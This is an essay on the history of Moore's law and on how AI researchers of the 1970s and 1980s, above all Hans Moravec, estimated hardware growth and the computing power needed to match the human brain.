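# Moore's law and what AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s made of exponential hardware growth

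## Moore's law and the arithmetic of repeated doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at about two years in 1975. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were trying to make programs play chess, understand sentences and recognize objects, on computers that kept getting cheaper and faster. Many of them knew that the growth was exponential, though they often didn't connect it with Moore's name. Few worked out what a machine a million or a billion times more powerful would do for their field, and those who tried disagreed sharply.

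Predicting AI progress from hardware growth requires four estimates: how fast computing power grows, how much of that growth reaches researchers, how much computing power is needed for intelligence, and how much a given increase in computing power improves AI. Someone could be right about the growth rate and badly wrong about the other three. The growth rate is the best documented of the four, although people have used "Moore's law" to refer to several different rates.

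### AI research and its machines

Most AI research of the 1970s was symbolic. In symbolic AI, programmers write symbols that stand for things in the world, rules for manipulating those symbols, and procedures that search for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. A chess program that examines sequences of moves and replies is a familiar example. With more computing power, such a program can search further in the same time.

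A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure shows the network examples and gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The amount of arithmetic grows with the size of the network and the number of examples, so more computing power allows a larger network or more training.

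The standard machine in American AI laboratories was the PDP-10, a mainframe that Digital Equipment Corporation delivered from 1967 and discontinued in 1983. It was time-shared, meaning that many people used it at once and each got a share of the processor's time. The first model was the KA-10, and the KL-10 was a faster successor. Memory was a constraint as well as speed. In 1969 the research company BBN wrote an operating system for the PDP-10 that could keep unused parts of a program on disk, largely because AI programs had outgrown the available memory. A computer's speed is usually measured in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, though this is a rough measure because one machine's instruction may do more work than another's.

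### What Moore plotted in 1965

An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors and other components, which engineers previously wired together one by one. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Moore (1965) wanted to persuade readers that these circuits would make electronics cheap. This was not obvious at the time, because most of the circuits made so far had gone into expensive equipment such as Minuteman missiles, as Moore recalled in a 1997 interview with Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*.

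Moore's argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and packaging over more of them, so each one costs less. But a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and past some point the wasted chips push the cost per component back up. At any moment, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

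The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Laws (2015) recounts in *Moore's Law@50* that Moore drew a line through five data points and extended it ten years to reach 65,000 components in 1975. Ten doublings take 64 components to 65,536, which is close to his figure. Moore also checked that such a chip was physically possible. At the spacing manufacturers could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Beyond ten years, he said only that the rate was more uncertain.

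Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, not the largest number that could fit on a chip or the speed of a computer.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years later the forecast had held up well enough for Moore to separate the trend into its causes. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, started from the single transistor of 1959, which sixteen annual doublings would turn into about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines for about 32. Together these give a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of roughly 100 for what Moore called device and circuit cleverness, meaning layouts that waste less of the silicon.

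Moore saw no reason for the growth in chip area or the shrinking of lines to slow down soon. But he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips, a type called charge-coupled devices, already came close to the tightest packing possible. Cleverness had been the biggest contributor, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Even so, he forecast chips with several million components within ten years.

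Mollick (2006), in a history of how the law became established, found that this forecast predicted the new rate correctly but not its timing. Charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown Moore had expected by 1980 came almost at once. Mollick measured a doubling time of about 26 months for memory chips between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s.

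He also noticed that Moore's graph has no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that no product of those years had come close to the potential limit. The line therefore tracks the limit of what manufacturers could produce, and a line for typical chips would have been lower and bumpier.

The popular doubling time of 18 months appears in neither paper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) attributes it to Moore's second forecast, but Moore told *Scientific American* that he never said it.

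### Who named it, and when

Moore did not call his observation a law. He credited the name to Carver Mead, an engineering professor at Caltech, and most later accounts do the same, but the date is uncertain. In *Moore's Law (1965, 1972?)*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, bapopik (2005) shared an Associated Press report that dates the name to the early 1970s. Mollick's account implies 1975 or 1976. In *Moore's Law*, a later message to the same list, Goncharoff (2015) reports that Mead co-wrote a 1976 paper for the US defense research agency DARPA that cites Moore several times without using the phrase. Mead himself, in a remark quoted on Caltech's page about him, was unsure whether he or a journalist named Waller had come up with the name.

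The earliest printed use of "Moore's law" in the Oxford English Dictionary is from *Science* of March 18, 1977. Mollick credits Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, who had an article in that issue, with first using the phrase in a general publication. The dictionary's quotation is from page 1111, a few pages after the ones Mollick cites from Noyce, so another contributor may have written it. Noyce's articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that year reprinted Moore's graph, which readers copied widely, but dropped the qualification that it covered only the most complex chips.

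Moore's law became a rule for the industry even later. Moore told Mollick that he did not think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast. By the 1990s companies were doing so, and Moore described the law as in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to compete and spent what it took.

A researcher in 1970 could have read Moore's article, but had no name for the trend it described. The absence of the phrase "Moore's law" from a 1970s AI paper is therefore almost no evidence about whether its author knew how fast computers were improving.

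### Four quantities that share one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four things that grow at different rates.

- **Components per chip** is what Moore plotted.
- **Processor speed** is how many instructions a machine carries out per second. It can rise while the component count stands still. Intel sold its 486 processor in a 20-MIPS version in 1989 and a 41-MIPS version in 1991, and Mollick notes that both had the same number of transistors.
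- **Price per component** is what one transistor costs, the quantity whose curve the robotics researcher Hans Moravec extrapolated in the 1970s. It need not fall as fast as the component count rises. On Moore's 1965 figures, the cheapest kind of chip would hold 20 times as many components by 1970 at a tenth of the price each, so the whole chip would cost twice as much.
- **Price-performance** is the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. For a laboratory with a budget this is the one that counts, and it depends on the whole computer and its running costs as well as on the chips.

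All four improved together for decades because of a convenient fact about transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its operating voltage by the same factor. National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the sums for a typical factor of 1.4:

1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip of about the same size and cost.
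2. Each one switches 1.4 times as fast.
3. The energy for one switch depends on the electrical capacitance of the wiring, which falls by a factor of 1.4, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by a factor of 2. Together the energy falls by a factor of about 2.7.

Twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often would need about 2.8 times the power if each switch used as much energy as before. The energy per switch falls by the same factor, so the new chip does about 2.8 times as much switching as the old one for the same power and roughly the same money. Moore had made a similar point in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. In practice, chipmakers did not always follow the scaling rules. For instance, they kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the rules called for lowering them.

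### The arithmetic

For anything that doubles at a regular interval,

growth factor = 2^(years / doubling time)

Ten doublings make 1,024, or about a thousand. Twenty make about a million and thirty about a billion. The time to reach a given factor is then the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Years to a million-fold increase | Years to a billion-fold increase |
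|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 1.5 years | 30 | 45 |
| 2 years | 40 | 60 |

A researcher who started counting in 1975 would therefore expect a million-fold increase in 1995, 2005 or 2015, depending on which version of the law they used. The gap looks much larger over a fixed number of years. Thirty years of growth multiplies the starting figure by a billion with a one-year doubling time, by a million with 18 months, and by only about 33,000 with two years.

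Most of the increase in speed comes near the end. If computers become a million times faster over twenty years of steady doubling, then after ten years they are a thousand times faster than at the start, which is only a thousandth of their final speed.

None of this settles which doubling time to use for the amount of computing a dollar buys. Nordhaus estimated that directly, from the prices and measured performance of more than 200 machines, going back to mechanical calculators. He gives the fall in price as a logarithmic rate, and dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by that rate gives the doubling time of price-performance. His estimates convert as follows:

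| Period | Fall in the price of computing, per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

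The rapid growth began in the mid-1940s, about twenty years before Moore's article and well before there were any chips, so nobody needed Moore to notice it. Growth was slowest in the middle of the period when AI researchers were arguing about hardware. Nordhaus calls this a slowdown of the 1970s, although in his regression it runs from 1975 to 1985, and he could not resolve its timing or its cause. The exact boundaries probably deserve little weight, but the contrast with what followed is too large to be explained by where he drew them.

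Nobody in 1985 had this series, but a researcher who extrapolated from accurate prices for the previous ten years would have expected a million-fold improvement to take more than sixty years. At the rate of the following decade, it would take less than twenty. A longer record would have been a better guide, since the total gain from 1945 to 1985 was about two million-fold.

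## How researchers learned that computers were improving so fast

People who noticed only that each new machine was better than the last could not tell whether to expect a tenfold or a million-fold improvement. They could work out when either would arrive if they knew the growth rate and assumed it would hold. Forecasts about AI depended on the further step of extrapolating that rate for decades, because a million-fold increase would take that long.

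Nearly everyone who used computers in the 1960s and 1970s must have noticed that they were improving. Far fewer people left evidence that they had a figure for the rate of improvement, and fewer still projected that rate twenty years ahead.

### Forecasts without a growth rate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Although there was not yet much of a trend to extrapolate, he predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, roughly 125 megabytes, to play the game well.

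In 1950, Turing predicted that computers would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits in fifty years' time, a forecast that reached further ahead than almost anyone else's. He based the figure on a guess at how much storage the imitation game would need, not on a growth rate. It was about the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. He thought ten million digits was already practicable, so his forecast required a hundredfold increase in half a century, or one doubling every seven and a half years. He also thought that computers probably didn't need to get any faster.

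Even people who made transistors did not always foresee how far costs would fall. Moore recalled in *No Exponential is Forever* that around 1960, industrial engineers at the telephone equipment maker Western Electric studied the time and materials involved and estimated that a transistor might eventually cost about 60 cents to make. By 1965 a transistor on an integrated circuit cost 8 cents, according to a price curve that Hans Moravec later compiled.

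Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, studied how the behavior of electronic components changes as they get smaller, much as aircraft designers study how a wind tunnel model relates to a full-sized plane. He worked on the question in *Microelectronics, and the Art of Similitude* in 1959 and presented his findings at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in 1960. A *New York Times* article quoted by pbokelly (2005) in *It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First* credits him with an observation similar to Moore's several years before Moore's own article. Engelbart's scaling argument gave a reason to expect components to keep improving as they shrank. Moore plotted dated points on a graph, which let him predict when the improvements would come.

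Later accounts often put Moore in the audience for Engelbart's talk. Moore told a later meeting of the same conference that he had missed the first few and attended several in the early 1960s, which is consistent with his being there in 1960 but doesn't confirm it. Other people in the industry were making projections too. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) wrote that he "was not alone" and described a 1964 conference panel of executives from Texas Instruments, Motorola, Fairchild and other companies.

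According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart predicted in 1960 that change would accelerate, and he adapted his research strategy accordingly. That research led to his 1968 demonstration of the mouse and of linked text on a screen. The Institute exists to promote Engelbart's ideas, so its account may make his planning look neater than it was.

The statistician I. J. Good also took better hardware for granted in his well-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper discussed a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Good suggested building it as a very large artificial neural network whose parts all worked at once, connected by tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers. He was counting on continued miniaturization, but his argument didn't depend on how fast it happened.

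In 1965 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had run the US defense research agency's computing office and funded several of the early AI groups, published *Libraries of the Future*. He cited a maxim that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. People would make roughly these errors if they projected steady doubling as a straight line. Licklider presented the maxim as a saying already in circulation, so at least some people at the time thought that underestimating the long run was a common mistake, though the maxim doesn't quantify it.

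### Kenneth Knight's measurements

Kenneth Knight made the most thorough early measurements of computer performance. He had written his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Tech on the evolution of digital computers and then taught at Stanford's business school. He published the measurements in two articles in the trade magazine *Datamation*, *Changes in Computer Performance* in 1966 and *Evolving Computer Performance 1963–1967* in 1968. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) calls these the references to cite on early computers, and suggests that very few of the people who cite them have read them.

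The 1966 article covers 225 general-purpose computers that came into use between 1944 and 1963. Knight did not run a test program on each of them. He calculated a speed for each machine from its specifications:

1. He took the time the machine needed for each basic operation, such as an addition or a division, and weighted it by how often real programs used that operation. For scientific work he got the weights from about 15 million operations in more than 100 problems. For commercial work he used nine business programs, including payroll and inventory control.
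2. He added the time the processor spent idle while it waited for input and output.
3. He adjusted the result for the size of the memory. He couldn't find a way to measure how much memory helped, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people and built their opinions into the formula.
4. He compared the resulting speed with the rent, expressed as the number of seconds of machine time that a dollar bought.

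Knight concluded that operations per dollar had grown by 81% a year for scientific computing between 1950 and 1962, and by 87% a year for commercial computing. The scientific rate is equivalent to doubling about every 14 months, or increasing about 1,200-fold over the twelve years.

His own fitted curves imply slower growth. For scientific computing the equation is approximately

ln C = 8.97 − 0.519 ln P − s

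where P is operations per second, C is the seconds of machine time that a dollar buys, and s is a shift that equals 0 for machines of 1962 and 2.50 for machines of 1950–52. Now compare an early machine with a 1962 machine that costs the same per second, so that C is equal for both. The later one is faster by a factor of e^(2.50/0.519), which is about 120. Over ten to twelve years, that is growth of roughly 50 to 60% a year, or a doubling every 18 to 20 months.

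This is hard to reconcile with 81%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, puts the average growth of computing power from 1940 to 2002 at close to 50% a year. A reader of Knight's article would most likely have remembered the higher figure and so overestimated the rate of growth.

Knight also found support for Grosch's law, a rule of thumb from the late 1940s that computing power rises with the square of cost, so twice the money buys a machine four times as powerful. He warned that the pattern might only reflect how manufacturers set prices. While the rule held, the cheapest way to get more computing was to share a bigger machine, as AI laboratories did with the PDP-10.

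Knight thought most people in computing had only a limited idea of how far the field had come in twenty years and greatly underestimated the improvement in performance. He had no survey to back this up, but if he was right, even the people who bought and designed computers had mostly noticed the growth but didn't know how large it was.

### What an AI researcher could read by the mid-1970s

News of the growth was easy to find. In November 1965 Willis Ware of RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, spoke to RAND's trustees and a group of Air Force advisers about where computers were heading. He reviewed the advances of the previous fifteen years and wrote in the published text, *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (Ware, 1966), that the technology was entering "a new and explosive phase".

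The popular science press also covered the subject. *Information*, Scientific American's 1966 special issue on computing, had an introduction by John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, and a survey of computer hardware by David Evans of the University of Utah. The leaders of AI clearly had access to discussion of hardware, though McCarthy's part in the issue doesn't prove that he had a growth rate in mind.

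Moravec's first essay on the subject better shows what an AI researcher could put together. Moravec was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory in May 1976, when he argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that AI needed far more computing power (Moravec, 1976). His section on the growth of processing power lists eleven references. Eight are *Scientific American* articles on subjects such as pocket calculators, microcomputers and magnetic memories. Two are from the trade magazines *Electronics* and *Computer Design*, and the last is a RAND book.

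Moravec assembled a price curve. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957 and $1 in 1960, and by 1976 a transistor in a cheap calculator cost a twentieth of a cent. Some of his evidence came from retail prices. A four-function calculator sold for $1,000 in 1966, $200 in 1970 and $5 in 1976. After allowing for gains in speed and reliability, Moravec concluded that the price of a given electronic function fell by a factor of ten every five years, which means it halved every 18 months.

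Moravec's essay never mentions Gordon Moore or Moore's law. He thanks *Electronics*, the magazine that had published Moore's article eleven years earlier, but the issue he cites is from October 1975. He therefore seems to have worked out the rate from prices, without relying on Moore's graph, using sources that any university library would have had.

### Rein Turn's forecast for the 1980s

The RAND book on Moravec's list, by Rein Turn, was the most technical forecast he cited. In a short paper also titled *Computers in the 1980s*, Turn (1974) projected hardware trends from 1975 to 1990. He started with individual logic circuits and estimated how fast they would switch, how much power and space they would need, and what they would cost. He used these estimates to derive the speed of whole processors of several designs, including some that do many operations in parallel. He projected the capacity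 and speed of memory separately.

The book grew out of a 1972 RAND report for the Air Force and included prices from a Navy forecast. By about 1985, a processor as fast as the IBM 360/195, then one of IBM's most powerful machines, would cost $35,000, and one as fast as the STAR-100, a supercomputer designed to run at 100 MIPS, would cost $50,000. The forecast looks several years too early, since even Intel's 486, released in 1989, started at 20 MIPS.

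Turn's own summary the following year, *Computer Systems Technology Forecast* (1975), was more cautious. It forecast at least a tenfold improvement in the performance of processors and memories in the systems of the 1980s, with similar gains in size, weight, reliability and cost. Turn attributed the progress in chips mainly to competition in commercial markets. His minimum was close to what happened, if Nordhaus's estimate of a ninefold gain in price-performance between 1975 and 1985 is right. A reader of Turn's work could therefore have expected either a factor of ten or a drop from millions of dollars to tens of thousands.

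Agreement among forecasters was weaker evidence than it looked. Few groups outside the computer manufacturers had the staff to make comprehensive forecasts, and those that did used the same material and read each other's reports, so they could easily all have made the same mistakes. They also disagreed about what better chips would do for computers. One competing forecast for the Air Force dropped MIPS as a measure, on the grounds that future systems would be networks of specialized processors shaped by the needs of software.

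### Who extrapolated the rate, and how far

Alan Kay used the growth of hardware to plan a product. In 1968, as a graduate student at the University of Utah, he was designing a desktop computer called the FLEX machine when he saw an early flat-panel display, about an inch across, at a conference. In *The Early History of Smalltalk* (1993), he recalled spending the rest of the conference calculating when the FLEX machine's electronics would fit on the back of such a screen. His answer was the late 1970s or early 1980s.

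Kay attributes the calculation to Moore's law, but nobody is known to have used that name in 1968, so at least his wording comes from later. *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, which he wrote at Xerox in 1972, is evidence from closer to the time. In it he described a notebook-sized computer and argued that trends in miniaturization and price almost guaranteed that much of what he described would soon exist. Kay had spent time at Stanford's AI laboratory before he joined Xerox, so AI researchers had some exposure to this way of thinking. He was looking about ten years ahead and asking when a known machine would become small and cheap, which is easier than asking what a machine a million times more powerful could do.

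In 1976, Moravec projected progress in computing ten years ahead. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he extended the same rate over twenty years and predicted that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 10,000.

| Forecast or measurement | Growth rate | Doubling time | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | None given | None given | 50 years |
| Moore, 1965 | Twofold every year | 1 year | 10 years |
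| Knight, 1966 | 81% a year (scientific computing) | 1.2 years | No forecast |
| Turn, 1975 | At least tenfold by the 1980s | None given | About 10 years |
| Moravec, 1976 | Tenfold every 5 years | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Moravec, 1978 | Tenfold every 5 years | 1.5 years | 20 years |

Moravec was the only person in the table who both had a growth rate and extended it for as long as twenty years. He was also the only one working in an AI laboratory in the 1970s. His colleagues may have done the same calculation in private, since the rate was public and the arithmetic takes a minute, but the fact that they knew computers were improving doesn't show that they did.

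A weakness of the rate in Moravec's 1978 paper is that he derived it largely from component prices, with only a few whole computers among his data. In the same paper he compared the PDP-10, then about ten years old, with new machines at a similar price and found the new machines ten times as fast. That is a doubling every three years, half the pace of his price curve. Over the twenty years of his forecast, the slower pace gives a hundredfold improvement instead of a 10,000-fold one.

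## Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were a million times too slow

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the May 1976 essay that contains his price curve, Hans Moravec tried to work out whether computers a million times faster would be fast enough for AI. He compared the PDP-10 with the human nervous system in two ways, and both times concluded that the computer was about a million times too slow. He forecast that in about ten years a million dollars would buy computing power equal to that of a human nervous system, which he called "human equivalence".

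Moravec came to the question while programming a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera. As he explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), a less technical version of the essay that he revised in 1978, the program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. He was almost certain that some further changes would help, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet. These needed little extra programming, but they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, making each test take days or weeks.

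### The estimate from human vision

Biologists had studied the retina in some detail by the 1970s. Its layers of neurons perform simple operations across the whole image, such as picking out edges or motion. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, does as much computing for its size as the retina does. He could then count operations:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated each image as a picture of a million pixels.
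2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it applies a thousand operations to each image.
3. The eye handles about ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels.
4. A KA-10 running carefully hand-written code took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds.

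A PDP-10 would therefore take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds, or about eighteen days, to match one second of human vision. Moravec then divided by ten, because a programmable computer can skip operations that are unnecessary for a particular picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s.

The PDP-10's speed is the reliable part of this calculation. The estimate of a thousand operations is the weakest, because nobody knew what most of the visual cortex did, and the thickness of tissue is poor evidence of how many useful steps it performs. Dividing by ten was also a guess.

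The number of PDP-10s needed also depends heavily on how the programmer uses them. Moravec thought that interpreted Lisp, the usual language of AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many as hand-written machine code. An engineer who took PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for this one job would need far fewer, and Moravec suggested that one might be enough.

The figure of 100,000 PDP-10s covers only vision. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that the visual cortex has between 1 and 10% of the brain's neurons. If the rest of the brain needs as much computing per neuron as the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need between one million and ten million PDP-10s.

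### The estimate from neurons

Moravec also wanted a measure of computing power that he could apply to a brain and a computer alike. He took one from information theory. If a device can move to any of N equally likely next states, and each move takes t seconds, then

computing power = log₂(N) / t bits per second

A completely predictable device scores zero.

A KA-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions in about a microsecond, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Programs that run the same instructions in a different order often reach the same result, so Moravec subtracted 18.5 million bits per second. He then added a little for data arriving from disks and settled on at most 10 million bits per second, or 10^7.

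For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change about once a millisecond:

(40 × 10^9 bits) / (10^-3 seconds) = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

The ratio is about four million, which Moravec called "about a million". A chart in the 1978 version places the KA-10 between a slug and a bee, with a Cray supercomputer about level with the bee. People using a PDP-10 had much less computing power than the ratio suggests, because sharing the machine left each user about 10^6 bits per second. Running an interpreted program could reduce that to 10^4, four billion times less than the figure for the brain.

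Moravec admitted that his assumptions about the brain were disputable. He assumed that neurons and their connections, not molecules inside the cells, do the computing. He also assumed that evolution had used the neurons efficiently and that each neuron is a simple two-state switch.

The number of neurons matters least, because Moravec's 40 billion was only about a factor of two too low. *Hostages* (2026) gives 86 billion for the human brain, and elsewhere in the same essay Moravec gave a hundred billion for animals of near-human intelligence.

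His assumption about firing was much further off. A neuron may be able to change state every millisecond, but Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. Firing and not firing are then far from equally likely, so the simple formula no longer applies. The 1976 essay has a fuller formula that weights each outcome by its probability. For a neuron that fires once a second, this formula gives about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, which shrinks the gap between brain and computer from a factor of four million to about 46,000.

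Moravec also made an error in the opposite direction by treating a neuron as a simple switch. Each neuron combines signals from thousands of connections, called synapses, which his sum leaves out. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that, at the firing rates he prefers, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross them every second. Moravec's 4 × 10^13 is inside that range because his overestimate of how often neurons fire offset his omission of synapses.

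Moravec himself pointed out a more basic problem, which is that he counted the brain's individual components but only the computer's instructions. A processor made of 100,000 components that each switch in 100 nanoseconds scores 10^12 bits per second if the components can switch independently, only 40 times less than the brain. A factor of about 100,000 in the four-million-fold gap therefore comes from comparing a brain wired for its job with a computer that follows general-purpose instructions. Moravec still thought the larger gap was the relevant one, because designing new wiring for every task would take far too long.

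### Powered flight and brute force

Moravec expected faster computers to change how people did AI research, and explained why with an analogy to aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before aeroplanes. Intelligence had likewise evolved separately in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals, which suggested to him that it was easier to build than people assumed. But flight was "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, as it was for Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, Moravec wrote, "a shingle will fly". Engineers could then work out the finer points of lift and turbulence by learning from their first, poor aeroplanes.

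On this view, AI researchers were like aircraft designers trying to perfect the wing because they had no engine. They looked for methods that needed little computing, even where there was no evidence that such methods existed. With more computing power, they could build crude programs, compare them by experiment and improve the ones that worked. Moravec also expected some gains to compound. Faster machines would run better compilers and better versions of MACSYMA, MIT's algebra program, and researchers would use those tools to write better AI programs.

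Moravec wrote in the essay that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow machines made them impractical. A brute-force solution tries possibilities until one works. Moravec didn't list these solutions or estimate how long any of them would take. Without the running times, the claim can't support his forecast, because a method that needs a trillion times more computing than anyone has would still be impractical on a machine a million times faster.

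The analogy has a similar gap. A shingle with a big enough engine will leave the ground, but somebody still has to work out how to steer and land it. Moravec would reply that people learn this faster by flying than by theorizing. His robot is good evidence for that more modest claim, since he had specific improvements in mind that he couldn't test.

Twenty years later, Moravec (1998) offered more evidence in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which listed what robot vision could do at different computer speeds. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line. At 10 MIPS they could follow complex gray patches, as self-driving vans of the time did, and at 100 MIPS they could follow roads. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. This fits his view that progress depended on hardware, but vision programs also improved over those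 years, and the list doesn't separate the two causes.

### The forecast of a million dollars by 1986

Moravec started his price forecast from the LSI-11, a small processor that cost under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 of memory would make a $1,000 machine, which he judged to be somewhat less powerful than a KA-10, a computer that had cost about half a million dollars when new. A million such $1,000 machines would reach human equivalence and cost $1 billion in 1976. For the price to fall to $1 million, computing had to become a thousand times cheaper.

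On Moravec's price curve, prices fell tenfold every five years, so a thousandfold fall would take fifteen years, until 1991. He forecast ten years instead, because he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five. He thought prices could fall a hundredfold in five years when a product first became cheap enough for ordinary buyers, as had happened with transistor radios and was happening with pocket calculators. Manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into stoves, washing machines and televisions, and he expected the effect to be even bigger this time.

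On Nordhaus's figures, the price of computing fell about ninefold between 1975 and 1985, not a thousandfold. It fell much faster in the next decade, and at Nordhaus's rates a thousandfold fall starting in 1976 would have been complete by about 1992. Moravec would have been nearly right about the growth if he had trusted his own curve. The curve also holds up over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several data sets and found that MIPS per dollar had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s.

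His starting price was a bigger mistake. In 1976 he assumed that a million dollars already bought the equivalent of about a thousand PDP-10s. According to Moravec's later figures, it bought about that many in 1990, when a personal computer as fast as the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, cost $1,000. Part of the discrepancy is that the 1976 price was for parts bought in bulk, while the 1990 price was for a complete computer.

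Moravec had forecast that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s in 1986. Computers reached that price by 2004, up to eighteen years late. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and performed more than 10 trillion operations a second. Each million dollars bought the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million PDP-10s.

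Moravec knew that a roomful of separate computers would be of little use. He devoted much of the 1976 essay to a network of sorting circuits that would let any processor send messages to any other and would cost no more than the processors themselves. He admitted that his software plans were only partly worked out.

### How Moravec revised the forecast

By 2004 Moravec remembered the original forecast somewhat differently. He recalled proposing an Apollo-scale project to connect a million microprocessors within ten years for a few billion dollars. In the 1976 essay, the machine at the end of the ten years was much cheaper. He also recalled that his colleagues found the estimate "horribly pessimistic", because most of them, including his adviser John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo-style project. He thought a supercomputer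 could have the necessary power in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did.

Moravec redid the calculation for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, this time starting from the retina, whose function researchers understood better than that of the cortex. By his estimate, summarized in *The Universal Robot* (1991), matching the retina would take a billion operations a second, about the speed of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and matching the whole brain would take ten trillion (10^13). In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, if the rate of improvement continued. His 2004 account gives a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

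The 1998 paper gives the full retina calculation. The retina has about a million output fibers, each signaling whether there is an edge or some motion in its patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Making a million detections ten times a second therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Scaling from the retina to the brain is harder. Moravec said in 2004 that he had scaled by the number of neurons in the 1980s and by volume in the 1990s, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 operations a second, or 100 million MIPS. By the 1998 paper's figures, it has only about 1,000 times as many neurons, which would give 10^12 operations a second, a hundredth of the estimate by volume. The 1988 estimate of 10^13 therefore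 can't have come from a simple neuron count.

Moravec thought chess supported the higher figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would have taken about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher or lower, Moravec could have found a three-hundredth or a third just as plausible.

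Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Computers usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and the brain appeared to have the same ratio. But one byte per synapse was a round number he picked for the estimate, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

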